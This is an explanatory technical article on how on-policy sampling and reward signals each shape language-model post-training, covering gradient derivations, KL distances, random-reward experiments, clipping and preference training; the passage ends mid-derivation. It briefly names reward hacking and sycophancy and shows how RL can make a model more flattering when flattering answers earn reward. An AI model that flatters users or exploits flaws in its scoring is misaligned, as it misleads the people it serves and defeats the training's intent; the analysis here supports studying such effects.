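# Separating the effects of on-policy sampling from the effects of reward signals

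## How sampling and reward each enter a training update

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text before it. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so for any prompt the model defines a probability distribution over responses, which researchers in reinforcement learning (RL) call a policy. Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of text, which teaches it to continue documents. A second stage, post-training, turns it into a model that answers questions, solves problems and declines some requests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides post-training into three kinds of optimization: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference fine-tuning, and RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer is correct.

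In SFT, developers supply responses and training makes those responses more likely. In RL, the model writes the responses, and a score called the reward determines which ones become more likely. The choice between them matters for alignment because the resulting models can differ in how much they lose of their earlier abilities, how well new skills transfer to other tasks, and whether they still refuse dangerous requests. They can also differ in sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring), and emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour that sometimes appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour).

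Switching from SFT to RL changes both the source of the training text and the weight each piece of text receives. If the two trained models then behave differently, either change could be the cause. The update rule is the place to start separating the two changes, because source and weight are distinct factors in it.

### The two objectives

Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ a response, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ the probability of that response under a model with weights $\theta$. SFT maximizes

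$$J_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\mu(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, $D$ is the collection of prompts, and $\mu$ is whoever wrote the target responses: people, another model, or an earlier version of the same one. RL maximizes the average reward $r$ of responses that the model itself writes:

$$J_{\text{RL}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

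These look unlike each other until one differentiates them. For a single prompt, $J_{\text{RL}}$ is the sum of $\pi_\theta(y)\,r(y)$ over all responses, and its gradient is the sum of $\nabla\pi_\theta(y)\,r(y)$. By the chain rule $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which turns the sum back into an average over the model's own responses. Lambert carries the derivation through token by token. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, and in the simpler algorithms one number multiplies all of them. The two gradients are then

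$$\nabla J_{\text{SFT}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\,1\cdot\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad \nabla J_{\text{RL}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

A step along the vector $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ makes $y$ more likely. Both formulas contain this vector, but they differ in where $y$ comes from and in the number that multiplies the vector. RL as written here is on-policy, meaning that the responses come from the current version of the model in training. Responses from any other source are off-policy data, and those written by a different model are also off-model data.

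This way of describing the methods goes back at least to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, a common RL algorithm that scores several responses to one prompt and reinforces those above the group's average. *DeepSeekMath* expressed SFT, rejection sampling, preference optimization and two RL algorithms in a single gradient formula with three components: the data source, the reward function, and a coefficient that the algorithm computes from the reward. For SFT, the coefficient is always 1.

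*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) points out that RL with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no baseline subtracted, is the same as sampling from the model and running SFT on the correct answers. The paper calls this "1–0 Reinforce".

### Constant rewards and baselines

Suppose every response earns the same reward $c$. One might expect the model to become more confident in whatever it already writes. On average it does not move, and the proof takes one line:

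$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[c\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=c\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y)=c\,\nabla\!\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)=c\,\nabla 1=0.$$

Probabilities must sum to one. If each response receives a push in proportion to how often the model writes it, the pushes cancel.

The same line shows that one may subtract any constant $b$ from the reward, a so-called baseline, without changing the expected update. Williams established this in 1992 along with the original algorithm, REINFORCE, and *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) repeats the short proof, adding that the baseline does affect the variance. The usual choice is the average reward for the prompt. Reward minus that average is the advantage. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, put both facts into one expression:

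$$\nabla J_{\text{RL}}=\operatorname{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big(r(x,y),\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big).$$

The expected update is a covariance, so it is zero when either of its two quantities is constant, and adding a constant to every reward does not change it. Reward noise that is independent of the response does not change it either. Something other than the expected update must therefore explain reports that some models improve under random rewards.

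Reward and sampling also play different roles in the covariance. Differences in reward give the update its direction, and if every response receives the same reward, the covariance is zero. Sampling, denoted by the subscript $y\sim\pi_\theta$, weights each response by how often the model writes it, so a reward attached to a response that never appears has no effect.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured how severe that limit is by rewarding models only for producing one exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which started with about a 3.5% probability of producing it, showed no progress for about 40 steps and then learned. Qwen3-1.7B started near 0.5% and never learned. Because the two models also differ in size, the paper's cleaner evidence comes from another manipulation, which used SFT before RL to raise or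 suppress the quotation's probability in a given model. RL converged quickly when the probability had been raised and failed completely when it had been suppressed.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when only final outcomes are rewarded, any algorithm may in the worst case need exponentially many reward queries to improve much on its base model.

### Three responses, worked through

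A small case makes the algebra concrete. A model has three possible responses to a prompt, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first is wrong and earns 0. The other two are right and earn 1 each, so the average reward is 0.4. The model stores one adjustable number, a logit, per response, and converts logits to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. For such a model the push toward a response is +1 on its own logit, minus the current probabilities on all three. Averaging over the model's own samples, the RL push on logit $i$ comes to $p_i(r_i-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward:

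| | Response 1 (wrong) | Response 2 (right) | Response 3 (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected RL push | −0.24 | +0.18 | +0.06 |
| SFT push, demonstrator always gives response 3 | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.9 |

RL raises both correct responses, and it raises the one the model was already more likely to produce three times as much. SFT lowers response 2, even though it is correct, because the demonstrator never wrote it. The SFT weight does not distinguish wrong responses from correct ones the demonstrator did not write.

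The example also shows that subtracting a baseline penalizes wrong answers without changing the expected update. People often cite this learning from negative examples as what sets RL apart. With raw rewards, a draw of response 1 has weight 0 and changes nothing. Subtracting the baseline of 0.4 gives that draw weight −0.4, which suppresses response 1, but it also reduces the weight on draws of responses 2 and 3 from 1 to 0.6. The average update over all draws is −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06 for the three responses, with or without the baseline.

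### Where wrong answers do make a difference

Negative weights can still change a training run, through four channels that the expected update leaves out.

Noise is the most basic factor, because a real step averages only a handful of samples. If the batch contains only response 2, the push is (−0.6, +0.7, −0.1) without a baseline and (−0.36, +0.42, −0.06) with it. The smaller push is easier to recover from if the sample was unrepresentative. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) compared pairs of baselines chosen so that their updates had identical variance, and the runs still differed. Low baselines made the policy concentrate on whatever it had happened to sample, while high ones made it shift probability away from those samples. So chance early in a finite run can determine which of several good answers it settles on, and the baseline affects how strong that influence is.

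The next channel is normalization. GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation of rewards within the group, which rescales the push for each prompt and so changes how much weight each prompt gets relative to the others. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that REINFORCE, rejection-sampling fine-tuning and GRPO each maximize a different increasing function of the probability of a correct answer. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a variant that divides by the success probability, which maximizes the logarithm of that probability and gives extra weight to prompts where success is rare. In the example, dividing by the success probability of 0.4 turns the RL push into (−0.6, +0.45, +0.15). This equals the SFT push toward a demonstrator who gives response 2 75% of the time and response 3 the other 25%, the same proportions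 in which the model already produces these two correct responses. On a single prompt, then, RL with a 0-or-1 reward is equivalent to SFT on the model's own correct answers, scaled by its success rate.

Many implementations take several gradient steps on one batch, and these usually also use clipping. After the first step, the samples come from a slightly older policy. Weighting each sample by the ratio of its new probability to its old one corrects for this exactly, but as *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) notes, the ratio for a whole response can grow or shrink exponentially with its length. Implementations therefore clip the ratio to an interval around 1 or use a separate ratio for each token.

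Han and Hu prove that a constant added to all rewards no longer cancels out of the expected update once the ratios are truncated or clipped. Subtracting the group's mean reward fixes this when each ratio covers a whole response, but it generally leaves a bias when the ratios are token-level, as is common in practice. In the algorithm analyzed in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a negative baseline discourages the policy from raising probabilities far above those of the policy that generated the samples, much as a penalty on drift would, while a positive baseline makes the policy more deterministic.

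If the samples come from $\mu$, all have weight $c$, and no correction is applied, the update is $c$ times the SFT update toward $\mu$. A constant reward on stale samples therefore pulls the model back toward the older policy that generated them. This effect can be useful. In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) show that in the off-policy setting with a penalty on drift, a constant shift in the baseline implements pessimism, the standard practice in offline RL of staying cautious where data are sparse.

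Any of these channels could have a large effect, and an experimenter who turns negative examples on or off usually changes several at once. Still, the algebra implies that with fresh samples the sign of the weights should matter less than their source. The forgetting results from a four-way ablation by Shenfeld and colleagues are consistent with this.

### Measuring how far a policy moves

Comparisons between training methods need a measure of distance between policies, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

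$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\big[\log P(y)-\log Q(y)\big].$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. The order of the two distributions matters because the average runs over samples from the first. Forward KL puts the target first and the model second. Minimizing the SFT loss is the same as minimizing the forward KL $D_{\text{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, since the two differ only by a constant. The loss grows without limit as the model's probability for something the demonstrator writes approaches zero, so the model has to give some probability to everything in the data. Reverse KL puts the model first, so it penalizes the model only for what it writes itself, and the model can score well by concentrating on part of the target.

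Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, shows that RL with a KL penalty is a reverse KL minimization. The penalized objective is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the model before RL, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Define a tilted policy

$$\pi^\star(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

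with $Z(x)$ as the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting it into the definition of KL gives

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^\star)=D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]+\log Z(x).$$

Apart from the constant $\log Z(x)$, the right side is the penalized objective divided by $-\beta$. Maximizing the objective therefore minimizes the right side, and the best attainable policy is $\pi^\star$. A small $\beta$ concentrates $\pi^\star$ on high-reward responses. Whatever the value of $\beta$, $\pi^\star$ gives zero probability to any response that has zero probability under the reference policy.

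Back to the three responses. Many policies are fully correct there, namely any split between responses 2 and 3. Which is nearest to the start? Shenfeld and colleagues prove that sampling from a policy and keeping only the correct answers gives the fully correct distribution with the smallest $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old})$. Here that distribution is (0, 0.75, 0.25). For any fully correct policy $q$ the distance splits in two:

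$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\log\frac{1}{P(\text{correct})}+D_{\text{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid\text{correct})\big).$$

The first part is $\log(1/0.4)$, or 0.92 nats, and no method that reaches full correctness can avoid it. The demonstrator who always gives response 3 is 2.30 nats from the starting policy. The extra 1.39 nats come entirely from preferring response 3 to response 2, which the task does not require.

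*RL's Razor* includes a theorem that RL reaches the nearest correct policy, under regularity conditions, when training is modelled as alternating between filtering the samples and refitting the policy to them. In the example, one exact round of that procedure gives (0, 0.75, 0.25). Ordinary gradient steps on three separate logits raise the logit of response 2 faster than that of response 3, so the ratio between their probabilities keeps growing from its initial 3 to 1, and in the limit response 2 gets all the probability. That endpoint is 1.20 nats from the start, which is nearer than the demonstrator but not the nearest correct policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that with 0-or-1 rewards every fully correct distribution scores the same, so plain REINFORCE does not favor the one that resembles the base model. Without a penalty, any closeness RL achieves must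 come from the training path, which starts at the old policy and moves by reweighting the responses that policy samples.

The distances of 0.92 and 2.30 put the new policy first. With the old policy first, both would be infinite, because the new policies give zero probability to a response that the old one wrote 60% of the time. Real models never assign a response exactly zero probability, so the distance is finite in either order, but the two orders can rank two models differently. Shenfeld and colleagues put the old policy first in the measure they use to predict forgetting.

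### Traits that nobody rewarded

Most of the effects that matter for alignment concern something other than the rewarded task. A reward for correct mathematics says nothing about flattery or refusals, yet these may change. The tilted policy makes it possible to calculate by how much. Let $s(y)$ be any measurable trait of a response, say 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it does not, and write $w=\exp(r/\beta)$. The constant $Z$ equals the average of $w$ under the reference policy, so the average of $s$ under $\pi^\star$ is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s\,w]/\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]$. Subtracting the old average gives

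$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s\,w]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s]\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(s,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

Training makes a trait more common if, among the responses the model already writes, the trait covaries positively with reward. It makes the trait less common if the covariance is negative, and leaves it unchanged if the two are unrelated. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses this covariance as an upper bound on how far RLVR can shift a model's safety, and shows that the shift is zero when safety and success are statistically independent.

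Suppose only response 3 in the example flatters the user. Its probability starts at 0.1. The tilted policy raises it to 0.16 with $\beta=1$, and as $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, the probability approaches 0.25, the proportion of flattery among the model's correct answers. SFT on the demonstrator's responses raises it to 1. SFT that fits its data perfectly moves every trait to the demonstrator's average, including traits unrelated to the task.

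Sampling and reward both enter the identity, and neither is sufficient alone to change a trait. The reward determines whether a trait increases or decreases, but the reference policy's own samples limit which traits can change, because a trait that never varies in those samples has zero covariance with the reward. This makes RL more selective than SFT on text the model didn't generate, but RL can still cause harm, for example by making the model more flattering if flattering answers receive higher reward.

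The identity describes only the optimum of the penalized objective, and many developers no longer use the penalty. Lambert lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the 2026 models trained without it. The identity also applies to each prompt separately. If training uses only mathematics problems, the formula covers flattery on those problems but predicts no change in responses to a request to build a weapon, because those responses received no reward. A real network shares its weights across all prompts, so its behaviour on that request can still shift, and only experiments can measure how much.

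### A grid for comparing experiments

The two factors in the gradient form a grid. Its two rows are the sources of the responses, and its three columns are the kinds of signal used to weight them. An informative signal tracks something about the response, such as correctness or human preference. An empty signal is constant or random. A teacher's signal comes from another model's evaluation of each token.

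| Who wrote the responses | Informative signal | Empty signal | Teacher's signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | RL with a checker or reward model; SFT on its own correct answers | RL with random rewards; SFT on its own unfiltered answers | On-policy distillation |
| Someone else | Preference optimization on other models' responses; SFT on demonstrations filtered for correctness | SFT on unfiltered text from others | Ordinary distillation on a fixed set of texts |

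Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. In on-policy distillation, the student model generates the response and a teacher model scores every token. *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* compares on-policy distillation to RL with the advantage replaced by the log ratio between the student's and teacher's probabilities.

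Comparing cells along a row varies the signal while holding the author of the samples fixed, and comparing cells down a column varies the author while holding the signal fixed. The popular contrast between SFT on human or foreign demonstrations and GRPO changes both the author and the way the reward enters, so by itself it cannot show which of them matters. In the empty column, where every sample has the same weight, the expected update is zero for fresh samples from the model itself, while foreign samples produce ordinary imitation of their author.

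In *DeepSeekMath*, rejection sampling from the current policy did about as well as sampling from the initial model early in training, and clearly better later, when the current policy had moved further from the initial model. Both versions used the same rule to keep correct answers, so this comparison isolates the effect of on-policy sampling fairly well. GRPO did better than rejection sampling from the current policy, which *DeepSeekMath* attributes to weighting answers by amounts that vary in size and can be negative. But GRPO scored answers with a trained reward model, while rejection sampling used a rule, so the source of the reward also differed.

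Even a comparison within one row or column can mislead, because other factors tend to vary with the one being studied. Learning rate is the simplest of these. In the three-response example, one step of size 1 moves the RL policy 0.02 nats from the start and the SFT policy 0.17 nats, nearly nine times as far, and the SFT policy is then also more accurate (0.59 against 0.50). Comparing forgetting after that single step would mostly measure step size. Shenfeld and colleagues dealt with this by training dozens of models per method under different settings and comparing the best trade-offs each method reached.

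Even after such tuning, a model that forgets less may do so only because it has moved less. That wouldn't undermine the claim that RL forgets less at equal accuracy, since moving less could be the mechanism. But distance is a confound for the claim that training on a model's own samples reduces forgetting even when models move equally far, so that claim needs a separate test.

Methods also differ in how much feedback they give. SFT and a teacher's signal specify every token, while a 0-or-1 reward gives one number for a response that may be thousands of tokens long. This difference can reverse a conclusion about what RL can learn. Clay and colleagues replaced the 0-or-1 reward for the film quotation with one based on edit distance, so that near misses earned partial credit. For a competition mathematics problem, they gave partial credit for intermediate steps. They report that with a sufficiently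 dense and correct reward, RL can teach behaviours to which the base model gives negligible probability. Updates still reinforce only sampled text, but partial credit moves the policy toward the target in stages, and each stage makes new responses likely enough to be sampled.

Data labeled "on-policy" can match the current policy more or less closely. Large training systems generate text with one piece of software and compute gradients with another, and Han and Hu describe how numerical differences between the two produce different token probabilities even with identical weights. Systems that generate and train in parallel also add a delay between generating text and training on it. Lambert reports that in one terminal-agent project the resulting instabilities were absent below 5 assistant turns and grew past 10. An experiment on short mathematics answers is probably close to strictly on-policy,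 but a long agent run may not be. When it isn't, the baseline, the clipping rule and the negative weights all affect the expected update.

The content of the data is the hardest confound to remove. Besides differing in probability under the current policy, text from another author may be more accurate, longer, more polite, or full of facts that the model lacks. Any of these differences could produce an effect that looks like a consequence of off-policy training. Self-SFT removes most of them by training on responses that the model generated before training began, usually filtered for correctness, but those responses become somewhat outdated as the policy changes.

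## Training on a model's own samples with random or no reward

With fresh samples and a reward that ignores their content, the expected update is zero, so training should on average leave a model where it was. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, reported a model that improved a great deal anyway. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with GRPO on a public set of mathematics problems, and varied only the rule for handing out rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition-style problems. These are its gains after 300 steps:

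| Responses that earn a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Those matching the untrained model's most common answer in 64 tries | 27.1 |
| Those matching a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A random half | 21.4 |
| Those that put any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Only the random reward is unrelated to what the response contains. Rewarding boxed answers favors responses that finish and state a result. Rewarding answers that match a wrong label also requires an answer that the checker can read, and Shao and colleagues add that many of the wrong labels are close to the true value. Both rewards can correlate with useful traits, which is enough to explain some improvement. Under the random reward, accuracy still eventually rose by 15 to 20 points whether the chance of a reward was 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001. When the chance was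 zero, every response earned the same reward and accuracy did not change.

By contrast, Llama 3 models and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly did not improve or got worse under the spurious rewards, and OLMo 2 improved substantially only with correct labels. Even among Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, only the non-random rewards produced clear gains.

### How clipping can give noise a direction

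The zero-update result assumes fresh samples, but in these runs the algorithm took eight gradient steps on each batch, which held 16 responses to each of 64 prompts. By the second step, some token probabilities had moved by chance, and GRPO's clipping rule began to affect the updates.

Let $R$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. With the usual clipping width of 0.2, GRPO ignores a positive advantage once $R$ exceeds 1.2, because the token has risen far enough. It ignores a negative advantage once $R$ falls below 0.8. Under random rewards, positive and negative advantages contribute equally on average. Call the size of each contribution $\mu$. The average push on the token is then

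$$\begin{cases}+\mu\,\nabla R & \text{if } R<0.8,\\ 0 & \text{if } 0.8\le R\le 1.2,\\ -\mu\,\nabla R & \text{if } R>1.2.\end{cases}$$

Inside the band the pushes cancel, and outside it only those pointing back toward the band remain. This affects likely and unlikely tokens differently because the band's edges are proportional to the token's old probability. For a token that started at 0.85, the upper edge is 1.02, which no probability can reach. The token can therefore rise to 1 without being pushed back down, but it is pushed up if it falls below 0.68. A token that started at 0.02 is pushed down once it rises above 0.024. Each new batch redraws the bands around the current probabilities, so over many batches likely tokens should gain at the expense of unlikely ones.

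Shao and colleagues found the predicted pattern: the average probability of sampled tokens rose during training with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it. They removed clipping in three ways. Deleting it from the loss made the runs erratic, and accuracy rose to high levels with some random seeds and fell with others. The other two methods changed the batch sizes so that the model took only one gradient step per batch, which keeps $R$ at 1. Those runs stayed within a stable range and showed no trend, but they also took an eighth as many gradient steps, which would slow drift from any cause. None of the three methods produced a meaningful gain on average.

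### The habit that random rewards amplified

Favoring likely tokens raises accuracy only if the model's likely behavior tends to produce correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often answers a math question by writing a Python program and predicting its output, although it cannot run code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, and those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers containing code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each type of answer had stayed the same, that shift alone would have raised the score from 49.4% to about 59.5%, roughly half of the gain.

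More direct tests support a causal role for the habit of writing code. Forcing the model to open with a sentence announcing a Python solution raised its score by 15.0 points without training, but the same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. An SFT version of OLMo 2 already wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21.0% of those were correct, compared with 40.0% of its answers without code, so reinforcing the habit was unlikely to help.

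Code use explains only part of the improvement. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any response containing Python, the boxed-answer reward stopped working, but the wrong-label reward did as well on MATH-500 as before. They name less repetition as another habit that training can bring out. When the model was trained with correct labels, code use rose sharply, then gradually declined as the model got better at reasoning in words, a decline that did not occur with random rewards.

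### Is clipping really the cause?

In the June 2025 version of their paper, Shao and colleagues called clipping a hypothesis and left the exact mechanism to future work. In their February 2026 revision, they present clipping as the explanation. Between the two versions, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the random-reward experiment with the same main settings in *Exploration vs Exploitation* and reached the opposite conclusion. In their runs, accuracy could fall with clipping on and often rose with it off. Clipping was active on at most 0.2% of tokens.

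They also derived a bound for these settings, by which the ordinary part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the bound compares only magnitudes and the ordinary part has a random sign. The ordinary part's total effect therefore grows with the square root of the number of updates, while a correction that always pointed the same way would grow in proportion to that number. If the ratio were exactly 17, the total effect of such a correction would match that of the ordinary part after about 300 updates.

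The two groups agree that clipping makes the model's outputs less varied. Chen and colleagues found that the policy's entropy, a measure of this variety, fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy could improve in either case. So clipping probably concentrates the model on what it already tends to write, but it is still unclear whether this concentration causes the gains in accuracy.

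Their own proposal is that strong models benefit because random rewards harm them less. Suppose 12 of 16 responses to a prompt are correct. Correct labels would give those 12 a combined advantage of 3, before GRPO's rescaling. Random labels remove all 3 on average. This loss is largest and most variable when half the responses are correct, which may well explain why weaker models had bumpier training curves. But the proposal explains the stability of strong models better than their improvement, because a signal that averages zero gives no reason for accuracy to rise, however small the loss.

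### Memorized questions and low starting scores

A rival explanation is that the benchmark was contaminated, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B had almost certainly seen many of the MATH-500 questions during pretraining. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each question and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete questions. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

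Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized, each with 5 or 10 calculation steps, and trained on them. With accurate rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. Random rewards gave unstable gains that were marginal at best and faded on the longer problems. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

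Wu and colleagues use the same clipping argument but hold that the high-probability tokens it amplifies spell out remembered answers. On the arithmetic problems, a typical token had a probability near 0.5, where the clipping band runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and limits increases and decreases equally. The experiment doesn't fully rule out the coding habit, because writing a program that nobody runs is little help in computing a long decimal. That habit might therefore also fail on these problems for reasons unrelated to memory.

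Results on the newer AIME competition problems agree with the arithmetic results. On the 2024 problems, Shao and colleagues measured a gain of 10.2 points from random rewards and 15.3 from correct ones. On the 2025 problems, which were written after the models' training cutoff, gains from weak and spurious rewards ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points.

Chen and colleagues object that a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 also gained from random rewards, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may have seen the same test questions, did not gain comparably. The Qwen result suggests that memorization is not sufficient for the gains. The Llama result is weak evidence that memorization is unnecessary, because they also report signs of MATH-500 contamination in both the Llama base model and DeepSeek-R1. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the memory mechanism inside the network and identifies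 layers that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recall. Its test cases are questions that went from wrong to right during training, which it assumes were leaked, so it can describe how recall might work but cannot establish how much of the gain came from recall.

Part of the gain may not reflect useful learning. When Shao and colleagues replaced the usual instructions with a paragraph of placeholder Latin, the untrained model's score rose from 49.4% to 68.8%, about two points below its score after random-reward training. Wu and colleagues similarly found that the base model did much better without its chat formatting, and that much of the apparent improvement from RL only brought the model up to that higher score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that RL should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training, a standard by which random rewards taught this model very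 little.

### The same noise with other prompts

In August 2026 Clay and colleagues showed that the gains from random rewards can depend on the training prompts. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on either 100 mathematics problems or 10,000 prompts from ordinary chatbot conversations. Training on the mathematics problems reproduced the gains. Training on the chat prompts barely improved performance on one mathematics benchmark and reduced it on another, while entropy jumped at the first step and stayed high.

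OLMo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, got worse in both conditions. After 400 steps of random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts, its score on grade-school word problems fell from 86% to about 32%. Its general knowledge score fell only from 65% to 62%, and its instruction-following score from 79% to 77%. With 10,000 prompts covering mathematics, code and instructions, all three scores collapsed around the same point in training.

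Clay and colleagues attribute the difference to the breadth of the prompt set. They argue that a narrow set sharpens the model's existing answers in one domain, while a broad set degrades its behaviour everywhere. Breadth may not be the only cause, because the prompt sets also differ in size and in how often each prompt repeats, and for Qwen in subject matter. Random updates can cause the damage without any bias. They average to zero but still move the model away from its starting point, and a well-trained model has many more ways to get worse than to get better.

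### Fine-tuning on unfiltered samples

SFT on a model's own unfiltered outputs removes both the reward and the clipping. The expected update at the start is again zero, but *On-Policy Distillation*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that this training made a Qwen3 model worse at following instructions.

Their explanation is that any finite batch moves the model slightly in an arbitrary direction. The dataset stays fixed, so the data are off-policy from the second step onward.

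Stale samples pull a model back toward the policy that generated them, so with unlimited data the drift would correct itself. With limited data, they pull the model toward the particular responses that were sampled. In the earlier three-response example, the third response has a probability of 0.1, so there is a 35% chance that it never appears in ten draws. If it doesn't appear, SFT that fits those draws perfectly will eliminate it. Real datasets often contain only one of the enormous number of responses the model could have generated for each prompt. For each of those prompts, training on the dataset is the same as imitating a demonstrator who always gives that one response.

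Drawing new samples after every round keeps the data on-policy but removes the pull toward the original model. If each round refits the policy exactly to $N$ fresh samples, the chance that two responses differ is multiplied on average by $1-1/N$ each round. With ten samples per round, this chance falls on average from 54% to about 19% after ten rounds in the three-response model. Variety disappears even though the process favors no response on average, and a response that drops out cannot return.

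Whether training on a model's own samples helps or harms also depends on the other training data. Thinking Machines found the samples useful as background data when teaching a model new documents, because they pulled the model back toward its old behaviour while the new documents pushed it away much more strongly.

Changing the sampling temperature makes unfiltered SFT shift the model in a consistent direction. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. At $T=0.5$, the three responses appear with probabilities of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and SFT moves the model toward those probabilities. The most common response in the example is wrong, so accuracy would fall from 40% toward 22%. If that response were correct, accuracy would rise from 60% toward 78%. The same reasoning helps explain why rewarding the model's own majority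 answer worked nearly as well as correct labels for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose common answers were often right. A temperature above 1 instead shifts probability toward rare responses.

Sampling without an informative reward can therefore make a model more or less varied, strengthen its existing habits without favoring good ones over bad ones, or weaken its skills. A random-reward run is thus a valuable control for developers who see an improvement after RL, and the conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends including one. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, training with correct labels scored only 7.7 points higher than training with random rewards, so a study without that control could attribute nearly four times that gain to the reward.

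## The same preference data used online and offline

The random-reward experiments kept on-policy sampling but removed the information from the reward. With preference training, researchers can instead keep the information the same and change the source of the responses. Developers collect judgments about which of two responses is better, then train the model either on those stored responses (offline) or on responses it writes during training (online). Online training has usually performed better, but researchers disagree about whether the fresh samples are the reason.

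### RLHF, DPO and online DPO

Each item in a preference dataset holds a prompt $x$, a winning response $y_w$ and a losing response $y_l$. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such data in two stages. The first stage fits a reward model $r$, usually under the Bradley–Terry assumption that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

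$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

In the second stage the model writes its own responses, and RL maximizes their learned reward minus a KL penalty.

DPO needs only one stage. The best policy under a KL penalty is the tilted policy, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Taking logarithms turns this around and expresses the reward through the policy, as $\beta\log(\pi^\star/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts one reward from another, so the Bradley–Terry formula yields a loss that contains no reward model:

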